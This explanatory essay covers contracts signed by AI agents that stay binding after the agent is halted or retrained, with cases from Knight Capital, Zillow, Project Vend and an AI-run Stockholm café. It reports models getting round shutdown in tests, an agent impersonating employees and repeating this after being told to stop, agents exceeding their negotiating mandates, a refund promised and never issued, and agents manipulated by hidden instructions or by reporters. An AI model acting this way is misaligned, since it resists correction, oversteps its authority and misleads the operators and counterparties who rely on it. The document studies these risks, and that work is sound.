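# Contracts signed by AI agents that stay in force after the agent is corrected

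## Why stopping an agent does not cancel its contracts

An AI agent is software that carries out a task by acting in the world, for instance by sending emails, filling in forms or placing orders, without a person approving every step. Some of these actions make contracts. When an agent rents a shop, fixes a price or orders stock, its operator, the person or organisation that deploys it and on whose behalf it acts, takes on obligations to the other party, called the counterparty. A commitment is any promise that law, market rules or self-executing code can hold the operator to. A correction is any step that changes or ends the agent's behaviour: a halt, new instructions, retraining, replacement, or withdrawal of its access to accounts and tools. Because a correction changes the software and not the relation between operator and counterparty, a commitment lasts until something ends that relation.

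A contract can last years longer than it takes to stop the agent that signed it. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts model output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job. That figure covers OpenAI's own research workloads, so a firm that runs a purchasing agent on rented software may well need longer. By contrast, the agent that manages a café in Stockholm signed a three-year electricity contract, according to Qahwa World's *Sweden Experiments With a Café Run by an AI Manager*.

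The 35 seconds also run only from the decision to stop. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the OpenAI document, recounts a case from 20 September in which a research agent got limited internet access through a configuration fault and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring caught the behaviour within 15 minutes, a person began to review it three minutes later, and the job stopped two and a half hours after that. No contracts were involved, but an agent placing one faulty order a minute over the same period would have placed nearly 170. The detection delay is the time from the first faulty commitment until the operator stops further ones, and even a perfect halt at the end of it does not cancel the orders already accepted.

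### What a contract is

In the common law of England, the United States and many other countries, a contract forms when one side makes an offer on definite terms, the other accepts those terms, and each gives or promises something of value. Most contracts don't have to be written or signed. The parties must also intend to make a binding deal, and courts judge that intention from outward conduct. Under *Smith v Hughes* (1871), the standard English authority, a person who behaves so that a reasonable observer would think he is agreeing to the other side's terms is treated as having agreed to them, whatever he privately meant.

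A supplier who receives an order with no visible errors from a company's purchasing account sees only the order, not the prompt, the forecast that the agent misread, or the bug that an engineer will find next week. Attribution is the legal rule that treats an automated system's action as the action of a particular person. Where it applies, a hidden malfunction does not by itself prevent a contract from forming.

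A party breaches a contract when it fails, without a lawful excuse, to do what the contract requires. Courts usually award the counterparty enough money to put it in the position it would have been in if the contract had been performed, a measure that English lawyers trace to *Robinson v Harman* (1848). Courts in civil-law countries such as Germany and France more readily order performance itself. The counterparty does not normally have to show that anyone was careless, so an operator cannot defend itself by showing that it has since repaired the agent.

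Suppose a food company uses an agent to buy packaging. On 1 March the agent misplaces a digit and orders 10,000 boxes a month instead of 1,000, for 24 months at €0.50 a box, which comes to €120,000. The agent pays a €10,000 deposit, and the supplier, which has no reason to suspect a mistake, accepts the same day. Each box costs the supplier €0.40 to make, so it expects a profit of €24,000. If the company discovers the error on 4 March and refuses the whole order before the supplier has spent anything, the supplier loses that profit. It can keep the deposit and claim the other €14,000, less whatever it earns, or reasonably could earn, by using the freed machines for other customers.

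### Four things that "undo" can mean

On 4 March the company's engineers begin undoing the error by restoring the agent from a copy saved on 28 February, before the error occurred. The restoration works completely. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) divides an agent's state into what it holds in its own context, which an operator can always roll back, and the changes it has made to the outside world, which an operator can roll back only in part. The supplier's acceptance is one of these outside changes. The restored agent has no record of ordering the boxes and may order them again.

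Next the engineers delete the order from the purchasing system. The deletion also works, but it makes matters worse because the company can no longer easily find the order, while the supplier still has its own copy. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) uses the term "orphaned effect" for an action that has already taken effect outside the system after a rollback has removed the identifier or other details needed to confirm or revoke it.

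Payments are harder to reverse than changes to files. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026), a paper on how agents can transact with outside systems, notes that the software coordinating an agent cannot undo a mistaken payment and can only compensate for it. Even if the bank returns the €10,000 deposit, the supplier's loss is still €24,000. The supplier no longer has the deposit to cover part of that loss, so its claim rises from €14,000 to €24,000.

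The company needs to end its obligation, and none of the three steps affects it. *Empty Commitments* (2026), which studies agents that promise what they cannot deliver, uses a formal definition of a commitment from earlier work on software agents. Under that definition, a debtor owes a creditor an action within a time window once some condition holds, unless something releases the debtor. The food company is the debtor here, and nothing in the definition depends on the state of its software. The obligation ends if the company performs, if the supplier agrees to release it, or if the contract is terminated or set aside. Termination ends a valid contract for the future, under its terms or by law. Setting a contract aside means having it treated as not binding because of a defect in how the parties made it.

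Zhai and colleagues sort agents' actions into four classes. Idempotent actions, such as reading a file, change nothing outside the agent. Reversible actions have an exact inverse. Compensable actions have no inverse, but a later action can bring matters to an acceptable state, as when a traveller cancels a ticket for a fee. Irreversible actions allow no compensation, or only at a prohibitive cost. The paper proves that no algorithm can avoid the cost of a compensable action that conflicts with the user's new wishes. The proof follows almost at once from the definitions, so it is more a way of framing the problem than a discovery about agents. It does show that tools and contract terms are places to look for improvement, because changing them can lower the cost of an action before the agent takes it, while a better planner cannot lower that cost afterwards.

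A signed contract's place in this scheme depends on its terms. Some contracts have a break clause, which lets a party end the contract early on stated dates or under stated conditions. Such a contract is compensable, and its exit cost (what the operator must pay or forgo to be free on a given date) is known in advance. Without a break clause, the operator depends on the counterparty's goodwill or on a court to end the contract early.

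Research on agents has paid little attention to this problem. In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) surveyed 435 works on agents that keep state between tasks and found that only 27 offered any rollback mechanism. They observe that outside commitments often cannot literally be undone, because the agent does not own them. The legal paper *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) similarly warns that kill-switches and rollbacks may not work for agents that take consequential and irreversible actions.

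### A corrigible agent can still leave contracts behind

Much of the technical work on correcting AI systems concerns whether the system will let people do it. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, gave the property its name. An agent is corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention, despite the default incentives of a rational agent to resist. They list four conditions:

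1. The agent tolerates, and preferably assists, attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not try to manipulate or deceive its programmers.
3. It tends to repair safety measures that break, or at least reports the breakage.
4. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct or shut it down, including when it creates new agents.

The packaging agent can meet all four conditions by stopping when told to, answering questions about the order honestly, not interfering with its monitoring and creating no other agents. The company still owes the supplier, because the conditions cover an agent's relation to the people who control it, while a contract creates an obligation to a third party whom those people do not control.

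One result in the same paper suggests that a willingness to stop could even go with indifference to what stays behind. Soares and colleagues examine a design meant to remove any motive to prevent or cause a shutdown. Let *N* be the value the agent places on outcomes in normal operation and *S* the value it places on them after someone presses the shutdown button. The agent maximises *N* if nobody presses the button and *S* + *f* if somebody does. For each action *a*, the correction term is

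*f*(*a*) = E[*N* | no press; *a*] − E[*S* | press; *a*].

Adding *f* cancels the expected value of *S*, so the agent expects E[*N* | no press; *a*] whether or not anyone presses the button. It therefore chooses as though shutdown would never happen, and would accept any loss in *S* for even the smallest gain in *N*. In the paper's example, an agent writing software for heavy construction machinery would not give up any *N* to make the machinery obey a shutdown command.

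The same reasoning applies to a lease. If this agent can rent a shop for five years at €2,000 a month, or at €2,001 with a break clause that is useful only if someone shuts the agent down, it chooses the lease without the clause. Soares and colleagues treat the machinery case as a failure because their fourth condition covers systems that the agent builds, but none of their conditions covers contracts that it signs. Operators do not build today's language-model agents to this formula, so the theorem does not predict what those agents will do. It does show that an agent's readiness to stop is no evidence that it has kept its operator's exits open.

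Earlier work on shutdown covers part of this problem. It considers what "shut down" should mean for an agent that has begun to construct a building. If the agent drops control of the machinery at once, it may endanger people nearby. If it takes down what it has started, parts of it must keep running for hours or days. Later definitions may cover more. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) defines a variant of corrigibility called shutdown instructability and shows that it implies avoiding harm to the user as well as appropriate shutdown behaviour. If the cost of leaving a contract counts as harm to the user, a shutdown-instructable agent would have a reason to avoid contracts that are expensive to leave.

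### How an operator comes to hold a bad commitment

Plain error is the best-documented way for an agent to make bad deals. In 2025 the AI developer Anthropic put a modified version of its Claude model in charge of a small shop in its San Francisco office. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the shop lost money over time. Each sale was complete within minutes, which kept the damage small. If the agent had signed a two-year supply deal with the same judgement, the deal would have gone on costing money after someone noticed the mistake.

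Counterparties also manipulated the agent in the same shop. Employees goaded it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* describes how one of them later talked it into a contract to buy a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. A colleague stepped in before the contract was signed, because a 1958 US law forbids trading in onion futures. These episodes show that an agent can be talked into a bad deal, but the employees were amusing themselves at their employer's expense, so it remains unclear how often strangers with money at stake would succeed.

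A contract can become unsuitable because circumstances change, even if the agent made no mistake. The contract may have been sensible when the agent signed it, but then demand fell, or the operator moved premises or changed its plans. This often happens with contracts that people sign, too. Retraining the agent cannot help in these cases because there is no faulty behaviour to correct.

The last route is so far hypothetical. An agent that expects to be replaced, and whose goals replacement would frustrate, has a reason to make replacement expensive by signing long contracts that only it can administer. This argument relies on the claim by Soares and colleagues that an agent can pursue almost any goal better if it continues to operate. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reviews the evidence that real models resist shutdown. In the most comprehensive test, Jeremy Schlatter and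 colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that requesting the next problem would trigger their shutdown. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, got round the shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. An instruction to comply cut this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. In a follow-up by Google DeepMind researchers, three leading models stopped resisting once the instructions explained how to comply.

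Thorstad reads these results as weak support for the larger fears about shutdown because they come from one task with no serious harm at stake, and the persistent cases came largely from one model. The results give even weaker support to fears about contracts. The models in that test avoided an interruption to work they had orders to finish. Signing a lease to deter one's own replacement requires foreseeing what the operator will later find costly, and the test offered no contract to sign. An operator would also struggle to recognise the behaviour, because long terms often come with a discount and an honest agent might choose them too. A cap on commitment length works without anyone having to determine the agent's motive.

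### What the counterparty is entitled to expect

Contract law has good reason to keep these contracts in force. The packaging supplier may buy cardboard or turn away another customer because it has an order for two years. If it had already spent €6,000 on cardboard that it could not use elsewhere, its loss would be €30,000 instead of €24,000. The food company chose the agent and gains from it when it works, while the supplier had no part in that choice and could not inspect the agent.

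An operator would also be worse off if it could cancel contracts whenever it retrained its agent, because the other party could not rely on them. A landlord would refuse to fit out a shop for such a tenant, or would charge for the risk. An electricity company would do the same if asked to hold a price for three years.

Some researchers want to make agents' contracts harder to breach than the law does. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) proposes blocking breaches before they occur, because compensation cannot undo every harm. Before taking an action that affects the contract, the agent must supply a mathematical proof that the action complies, and a separate program checks the proof. The protection does not depend on the agent's willingness to comply, so a retrained or replaced agent behind the same check would face the same contract. This is attractive to a counterparty, but an operator who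 discovers that the contract itself was a mistake would no longer be able to breach it and pay compensation.

By contrast, *Tracking State Footprints* argues that agents issue many requests that they will later abort or retry, and that outside systems should adapt, for example by treating each request as tentative until the agent confirms it. The two proposals conflict less than they seem to, because they can apply at different times. Before confirmation, the supplier has made no irrevocable promise and bought no cardboard, so a cancelled request costs it little beyond the capacity it held back. After confirmation, the supplier starts spending money because of the order, and correcting the agent from then on is too late to save the operator from paying.

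## What automated systems have committed their operators to

On a stock exchange, an order becomes a binding trade as soon as the exchange matches it with someone else's, so a firm has almost no time to withdraw a mistaken order. On 1 August 2012, software at the American brokerage Knight Capital accidentally made more than four million trades in about 45 minutes. The software did not use AI. Knight stopped it the same morning but still had to deal with everything it had bought and sold.

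### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, gave an official account in its order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight accepted the order as a settlement, without admitting or denying its findings.

A Knight program called SMARS passed customers' share orders on to the exchanges, often in several smaller pieces. The fault in SMARS dated from 2003, when Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left its code on the servers. Power Peg had relied on a counter to stop sending orders once the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved that counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg. In July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme due to start on 1 August. The new code reused the switch that had once turned Power Peg on. A technician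 copied the new code to seven servers but missed the eighth, and nobody checked the work.

When the market opened, the eighth server still had the old code, so the switch turned on Power Peg. With its counter gone, Power Peg kept sending orders long after the customers had their shares. SMARS turned 212 customer orders into over four million trades in 154 stocks, covering more than 397 million shares. Knight ended up about $3.5 billion "long" in 80 stocks, meaning it owned shares it did not want. It was also about $3.15 billion "short" in another 74, meaning it had sold shares it did not own and would have to buy them to deliver. Together, these positions grew by nearly $150 million a minute.

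Knight could have found the fault before trading began. From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alarms, and staff did not usually read them when they arrived. At 9:30, when the market opened, senior staff saw large positions growing in an account that held trades the system could not match to any customer's order. The account collected trades from several sources, so they could not quickly tell where the positions were coming from.

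Knight had no written procedure for an incident like this, and its engineers searched for the fault while SMARS stayed connected to the exchanges. Their first attempts at a correction did not help, and one made the problem worse. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly, and orders that reached those servers then turned on Power Peg there too. The engineers had taken the natural first step of going back to an earlier version, but that version contained the fault.

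Knight monitored its risk during the trading with a tool called PMON. PMON displayed positions after the trades had happened and had no connection to the software that sent orders. To stop the trading, a person had to know each account's limit, which PMON did not display, see that a position had passed it, and get someone else to act. PMON also lagged when trading was heavy, so some of its figures that morning were wrong. The account where the trades piled up had a limit of $2 million, which no software enforced. At the morning's average rate, the positions would have passed that limit in less than a second.

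Other controls at Knight could block orders, but only before the orders reached SMARS, where the fault lay. Knight had no control that compared the orders leaving SMARS with those that had entered it. A price cap did cover SMARS, but it did not apply to orders that Knight had received before the market opened for the opening auction, including the 212 orders.

### The market access rule

Regulators had foreseen this type of accident. In November 2010 the SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, usually called the market access rule, for brokers that connect directly to exchanges. The rule requires controls reasonably designed to block orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits for each customer and for the firm as a whole. The controls must also catch orders with the wrong price or size and apparent duplicates. The firm must review them at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify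 that they comply.

Knight had carried out reviews and found that it complied. Its first assessment listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, but did not consider what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. The chief executive's certificate, through a drafting error that he did not notice, stated only that Knight had "processes" for complying. In a smaller accident in October 2011, one of Knight's trading desks went on using test data from a weekend exercise when the market opened on Monday, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed the system responsible and added an item to a checklist. The SEC criticised it for responding only to that exact problem.

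The SEC concluded that Knight broke the rule because its limits were not linked to order entry. Operators of AI agents can learn from this that a limit on a dashboard helps only if somebody is watching and can react faster than the software acts, and that a check early in a process cannot catch an error that arises later.

### What happened to the trades

Stopping SMARS did not cancel the trades it had already made. US exchanges can cancel clearly erroneous trades, but after the sudden market crash of May 2010 they had adopted fixed thresholds so that traders would know in advance which trades would stand. In an incident affecting many stocks, a trade could be cancelled only if its price was at least 30% away from a reference price. The New York Stock Exchange therefore cancelled trades in only six stocks, although the SEC counted 37 whose price moved by more than 10% while Knight made over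 half of all the trades in them.

Cancelling more trades would have helped Knight but hurt people who had traded at the displayed prices, some of whom had already bought or sold something else as a result. An operator also cannot safely reverse trades on its own authority, as the Singapore trading platform Quoine learned in a dispute with the company B2C2, discussed in a later section.

Knight therefore had to sell the shares it owned and buy back those it had sold short. It disposed of part of the position during the day, and according to press reports, Goldman Sachs bought most of the rest at a discount. The final loss was more than $460 million, or about seven cents for every dollar of the positions. Within a week Knight had to accept $400 million from outside investors in return for most of the company, and in July 2013 it merged with a rival, GETCO. The SEC also fined it $12 million.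 The faulty orders had broken the market access rule and also short-selling rules, because Knight had not arranged to borrow the shares it sold.

### Zillow Offers

A home buyer pays weeks after signing the contract, but cannot back out during those weeks for free. Zillow, an American property website, started a business called Zillow Offers in 2018 to buy homes directly from their owners, repair them and resell them. It based its offers on software estimates of what each home would sell for several months later. In 2021 it began, in some cities, to treat its published automatic valuation as an opening cash offer. By the end of September that year, Zillow owned 9,790 homes and had contracts to buy 8,172 more.

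Zillow discovered only gradually that its estimates had become too high, as it compared what it had paid for houses with what it now expected buyers to pay. In mid-October the company announced that it would sign no new purchase contracts for the rest of the year, and blamed a backlog of repairs. On 2 November it closed the home-buying business altogether, and its chief executive, Rich Barton, said instead that house prices had proved far harder to forecast than the company had expected.

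The October pause stopped new contracts, as Zillow intended, but the company kept buying the homes it had already signed for. In November it wrote down the homes it owned by $304 million and forecast a further loss of $240 million to $265 million, mainly on homes it had not yet bought. If all of the forecast loss fell on the 8,172 open contracts, it came to about $30,000 a home, and nearly half of the combined loss came from homes Zillow did not own on the day it paused.

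It is hard to say how much of Zillow's loss the pricing model caused. The model had to predict prices months ahead, in a market that rose very quickly in the first half of 2021 and then slowed. But managers chose how many homes to buy based on its predictions. In the third quarter Zillow bought 9,680 homes and sold 3,032, when it could not find enough workers to repair the homes it already had. Press investigations and a shareholder lawsuit later described an internal programme called Project Ketchup, under which managers raised offers above the software's figures to win more sellers. If that account is right, a more accurate model would have reduced the loss but not prevented it.

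Zillow's larger rival Opendoor gives some support to this reading, because it also relied on software to price homes in the same months and stayed in business. Opendoor had heavy losses of its own when prices fell in 2022, so the comparison is imperfect.

When Barton announced the closure, he acknowledged that Zillow could have adjusted its model and continued. The adjustment would have changed only later offers, not the prices in contracts that sellers had already accepted.

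Zillow's annual report for 2021 shows a pre-tax loss of $881 million for its home-buying segment. That figure includes wages, interest and the cost of closing down, so it overstates the loss from bad pricing. In early 2022, Zillow reported that the homes were selling faster and on better terms than it had forecast in November 2021. It completed the wind-down in the third quarter of 2022, about a year after it stopped making offers.

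### The onion contract

Language-model agents have handled much smaller sums than Knight's router or Zillow's model, but they can make promises that those systems could not, because they negotiate in ordinary language. In the second phase of Project Vend, the office shop that Anthropic described in December 2025, an agent called Claudius ran the shop and another, Seymour Cash, acted as its chief executive. Seymour Cash drafted the terms of the onion contract, which an engineer at the company had proposed.

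Under those terms, the engineer would buy 400 pounds of onions in January, and the shop would not handle them. If the price was above $0.65 a pound, the shop would pay the engineer the difference, and if it was below, the engineer would pay the shop. Seymour Cash gave the "baseline" as $260, which is the value of the onions at the fixed price and a poor measure of what the shop could lose. At $0.80 a pound, the top of the range that the agent had found, the shop would owe $60. At $1.95 it would owe $520, and the draft set no upper limit.

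Seymour Cash cancelled the plan after a colleague pointed out the ban on onion futures, leaving the shop with no obligations or costs. A court would probably have refused to enforce the deal anyway, since courts do not usually enforce contracts that a statute prohibits. That protection would not have applied if the agents had been equally careless in a contract for a lawful product.

Anthropic had given Claudius no way to make payments, so that it would have to check with a person before buying anything. This was a sensible control on purchases, but the onion contract required no payment until January, so Claudius could have agreed to it without asking. The same gap appeared when an employee reported thefts from the shop's fridge. Claudius asked the employee to become its security officer and opened wage negotiations at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum. It backed off when someone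 pointed out that it had no authority to hire.

Taking payment can also create obligations. Anthropic gave Claudius a tool for making payment links, which let it collect a customer's money before ordering the goods. This protected the shop against customers who failed to pay, but the shop then owed each paying customer the goods or a refund. According to Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona*, an agent in an earlier vending-machine simulation told customers that it would issue refunds and never did.

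A second agent, Seymour Cash, was a poor supervisor. It had announced that all financial decisions needed its approval. It turned down over a hundred of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many. Both agents ran on the same underlying model, and Anthropic found that they had many of the same weaknesses. A fixed procedure worked better. The company made Claudius look up prices and delivery times before it answered a request, which led to higher prices and more realistic promises.

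Employees were the main testers of this shop, but Anthropic also lent the system to reporters at the Wall Street Journal. The reporters manipulated the agent into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

### A café in Stockholm and a shop in San Francisco

Andon Labs, Anthropic's partner in Project Vend, has since put agents in charge of larger businesses. In mid-April 2026 it opened a café in Stockholm run by an agent called Mona, which first ran on Google's Gemini model. Mona arranged the café's electricity and internet contracts. According to Qahwa World, a coffee-trade outlet, the electricity contract lasts three years. That is the longest commitment reported for any of the agents described here.

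People at Andon Labs signed the lease for the Stockholm café and gave it to the AI agent, Mona, according to the company's announcement ("we signed a lease"), quoted by lukaspetersson in *Andon Labs deploys AI agent to autonomously run a café in Stockholm*. People also signed for the San Francisco shop. The staff in both places have contracts with the company, as PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports for Stockholm and Lichtenberg (2026) reports for San Francisco in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*. So people put the company's name to the employment contracts too, even though Mona chose whom to hire.

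The electricity contract is different, because the agent appears to have made it. An AI agent is not a legal person, so the customer must be Andon Labs or some other company or person behind the café. The cost of leaving early depends on the terms. If this is a fixed-price contract of the usual kind, the supplier can charge the customer for what it loses by the early exit, and that loss is larger if market prices have fallen since the contract was signed.

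The café may well not need electricity for the full three years of its contract. PBS's *The barista is human* noted in May that it was unclear how long the experiment would last. Tuutti's (2026) *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* reported that the café was still losing money in November. It made fewer than ten sales on most days, and on many of those days the fees for running the model equalled or exceeded the takings. A cautious manager might have paid more for electricity to get a shorter contract.

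Mona, the agent that made the contract, has since moved from Gemini to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a barista told Nextgov/FCW (*Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop*, 2026). The change gave the café no right to leave its electricity supplier. This is a small example of a contract outlasting the model that signed it, and nobody has reported a loss from it.

Mona also took payment from customers for things the café had yet to provide. One customer paid $952 for 300 codes that people could exchange for coffee, and a start-up paid $317 to have a pastry named after it for three months. The two payments equal more than a quarter of the café's revenue in its first two weeks. If Andon Labs had closed the café the next day, it would have owed coffee or money to anyone who still held a code, and probably a partial refund to the start-up. An operator that checks only its agent's purchases will miss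 these obligations.

The purchasing errors were more visible. PYMNTS lists 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove, 6,000 napkins, and ten separate orders to one supplier within 48 hours, which wasted $106 on delivery. The staff found these errors because they had to deal with the goods, and they put the strangest purchases on a shelf they called the Hall of Shame. Mistakes in a contract for electricity or software could go unnoticed for longer because there would be no physical goods to deal with.

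When Mona noticed a mistake, it often sent the supplier several e-mails with the subject "EMERGENCY" to cancel or change the order. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), who quotes this detail from Andon Labs' post, objects that the suppliers never agreed to take part in an experiment, and argues that a person should approve any outgoing action that affects other people. A cancellation that is free for the operator may still take up an hour of a supplier's time, and a supplier that has received several such e-mails has less reason to be generous about a larger mistake.

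Mona wrote to the alcohol licensing department under the name of an Andon Labs employee because it reasoned that officials would answer a person faster. The company told it to stop, but it did the same thing again under another employee's name. Until an instruction to stop works, the agent has not been corrected and the detection delay continues. Other organisations' identity checks were sometimes more reliable than the company's instruction. Many Swedish services require BankID, an electronic identity that belongs to a particular person. The police website for outdoor seating permits did not require it, so Mona applied by itself, with a sketch of a street it had never seen. The police sent the application back for revision.

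### How often agents exceed their authority

Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, set out to measure a rate, which stories from two companies cannot give. In Liu's test, SovereignNegotiation-Bench, an agent negotiates for a simulated person over matters such as a refund, a hospital bill, a deposit or the sale of used goods, against an opponent that follows a fixed script. The test pairs each of 252 situations with seven opponent tactics, making 1,764 scenarios. Liu ran 17 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on 1,435 of these and kept the rest for development.

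Each agent receives a mandate with two thresholds. For example, an agent selling a bicycle may accept €300 or more by itself, must ask the owner about any offer between €250 and €300, and must never accept less than €250. Asking uses one turn of the negotiation, and the simulated owner always approves an offer that meets the current lower limit. The agent also needs the owner's approval before sharing some documents.

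Agents broke the rule about asking first in 2% to 23% of episodes, depending on the model, and in about 12% on average. These figures include unapproved documents as well as unapproved deals, so they are upper bounds on how often agents made an agreement they should have asked about. A separate count covers agreements worse than the lower limit, which agents should not have made at all. Those occurred in 1% to 26% of episodes, but in no more than 13% for 16 of the 17 models.

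Gemma-4-26B-A4B had the best overall score but broke the rule about asking in 10% of episodes, while Granite-4.2-30B, which scored much lower, broke it in 2%. An operator that chooses an agent by general negotiating ability could therefore get one that exceeds its authority more often.

Liu also changed the instructions during some negotiations. In 30% of the situations, the owner raised the lower limit at the third turn, as the bicycle's owner would by now refusing to take less than €270. Of the agreements that agents reached after such a change, 13% met the old limit but not the new one. New instructions are among the most common ways to correct an agent, and this result suggests that operators should not assume they take effect in negotiations already under way.

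An opponent that hid an instruction in its own message raised the share of episodes with a breach of duty by 16 percentage points, compared with a cooperative opponent. The instruction could, for example, be presented as an automated compliance check that required the agent to hand over a passport number or accept an offer. False deadlines and invented legal limits had almost no effect.

In Liu's paper, 48% of all agreements involved at least one breach. That figure includes unauthorised deals, but also cases where agents revealed private facts or the lowest price their owner would accept. Such disclosures cost the owner money but do not take the agent outside its authority. This distinction makes one of Liu's less successful remedies look better from an operator's point of view. Ordinary code that checked binding actions removed nearly all unauthorised agreements on Qwen3.5-9B, the only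 model Liu tested it with. It did not significantly improve the overall score because it did not read messages and so could not prevent disclosures.

These rates do not carry over directly to a business that uses a leading commercial model, because Liu tested none. The largest model in the study had about 120 billion parameters, most models ran with extended reasoning switched off, and the scripted opponent took more advantage of disclosures than present-day AI negotiators do. However, the task was not unreasonably hard. A simple rule-based program succeeded in 92% of scenarios without once exceeding its authority, although Liu wrote it with some knowledge of how the scenarios were made.

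Even a good test does not show whether operators would notice bad deals in practice. Liu cites trials at Anthropic in which agents traded on behalf of employees. The quality of the model affected the prices they got, and in one trial the employees did not notice the difference.

### Why the large losses come from older systems

None of the language-model agents described here left its operator with a large documented loss after a correction, largely because they had little spending authority. Claudius could not pay for anything without a person, and Mona mostly ordered groceries and supplies for one small café. By contrast, Knight's router could commit the firm's capital without anyone's approval, and each of Zillow's contracts was for a whole house. An agent as reliable as Mona could lose as much as Knight or Zillow did if it had that much authority.

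Knight's case became public through a regulator, and Zillow had to report its losses to shareholders. Anthropic and Andon Labs published their agents' mistakes because the experiments were meant to find them. A private company that pays a supplier €20,000 to cancel a bad order has no general duty to tell the public, and some reason not to. The absence of published losses is therefore weak evidence that they are rare, and these cases give no basis for estimating how often an operator should expect a loss.

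## Deciding whether the operator is bound

An operator that discovers an unwanted contract may turn out to owe nothing under it. A lawyer would usually work through four questions in this order:

1. Did the two sides reach an agreement?
2. Does the law treat the agent's action as the operator's?
3. Did the agent have authority to make this contract?
4. If it did not, did the counterparty have reason to doubt its authority?

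Whether the operator is bound depends on what happened up to the moment the contract formed, so correcting the agent later does not change the answer. The rules vary between countries, and judges have had little chance to apply them to language-model agents. The law firm Baker McKenzie observed in June 2026 that few US statutes or decisions mention AI agents.

### Was there an agreement?

An agent that writes to a landlord that "three years might work for us" is still negotiating, but it has probably made an offer if it names the premises, the rent, the start date and the length of the lease, and asks the landlord to confirm. Agents that negotiate in ordinary language can make an offer without doing anything that looks like signing.

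An offer can also stay open after the operator halts the agent that made it. In English and US law, whoever makes an offer can generally withdraw it until the other side accepts, but the withdrawal takes effect only when it reaches the other side. In *Byrne v Van Tienhoven* (1880), a seller in Cardiff posted a withdrawal while his offer was still on its way to New York. The buyers accepted before the withdrawal arrived, and the court held the seller to the contract. So if an agent sends a landlord an offer on Friday, the operator halts the agent on Monday, and the landlord accepts on Tuesday, the operator has a lease.

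In most of the United States, the operator could not avoid the contract by arguing that no human agreed to it. According to the law firm Proskauer, every state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model statute from 1999. Section 14 of UETA covers "electronic agents", meaning programs that act or respond without a person reviewing each step. Under the Massachusetts General Court's *Section 14*, two parties' electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" the agents' actions or the resulting terms. An electronic agent can also form a contract with a person. UETA applies only if both sides have agreed to deal electronically, but a court can infer that agreement from their behavior.

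UNCITRAL, the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law, adopted a similar rule in July 2024 in its Model Law on Automated Contracting, which countries can copy into their own law. Under Article 5, a court may not refuse to enforce a contract solely because no person reviewed or intervened in the steps that formed it. The article also protects individual actions by an automated system, such as an offer, an acceptance or a notice of termination, in the same way.

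The words "sole ground" mean that Article 5 removes only one objection. If a framework agreement between two companies requires a person to approve each order, for example, an order without that approval can still be challenged. Section 14 of UETA likewise leaves the terms of the contract to ordinary contract law.

### Whose act was it?

Section 9 of UETA attributes an electronic record or signature to a person if it was that person's act. The counterparty can prove this in any manner, including by showing that a security procedure worked. Under the official comments, the actions of a person's electronic agent count as the person's own because the program is considered a tool. The supplier that received the mistaken order for 10,000 boxes a month could point to the food company's purchasing account, the login records and the €10,000 deposit. Attribution is necessary but does not settle whether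 the company is bound, because section 9 leaves the order's legal effect to the circumstances and other law.

The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 protects contracts made by electronic agents only if the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". Baker McKenzie reads this as leaving courts to decide when attribution is appropriate. The condition matters most in New York, whose own electronic signature law does not mention electronic agents. Proskauer expects a New York court to look to E-SIGN, and perhaps to UETA and its comments, for guidance.

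Proskauer also points out a weakness in UETA's reasoning. According to the official comments, the intention needed for a contract comes from "the programming and use of the machine", as though the same person did both. Today one company trains the model, another may build the agent, and the operator often writes only the instructions. A developer could, for example, program a shopping agent to favour a partner's shop over cheaper ones. Proskauer doubts that this would move the operator's obligation to the developer. The operator might have a claim against the developer, but providers of early agent products disclaimed responsibility in their terms of service and asked users to cover claims arising from their use of the products.

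American courts were holding companies to their computers' mistakes before these statutes existed. In *State Farm v Bockhorst* (1972), a federal appeals court held an insurer to a motor policy that its computer had wrongly reinstated. The court reasoned that a computer only follows the information and directions that people give it. That is a poor description of a language model, so a court would need a different reason to reach the same result today.

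Article 7 of the UNCITRAL Model Law supplies one, because it does not depend on how predictable the system is. If the parties have agreed on a procedure for attribution, perhaps in the rules of a trading platform, that procedure applies between them. Otherwise the action belongs to "the person who uses the system for that purpose". The Guide to Enactment that UNCITRAL (2025) published with the Model Law lists factors for identifying this person:

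- who deployed the system;
- who controlled its settings and the action;
- who benefited from the action;
- the nature and purpose of the contract;
- the customs of the trade and the parties' own past practice.

A food company that rents a purchasing agent from a software firm would normally be the user under this test, even though the software runs on the firm's servers. The food company would not need to know about each order.

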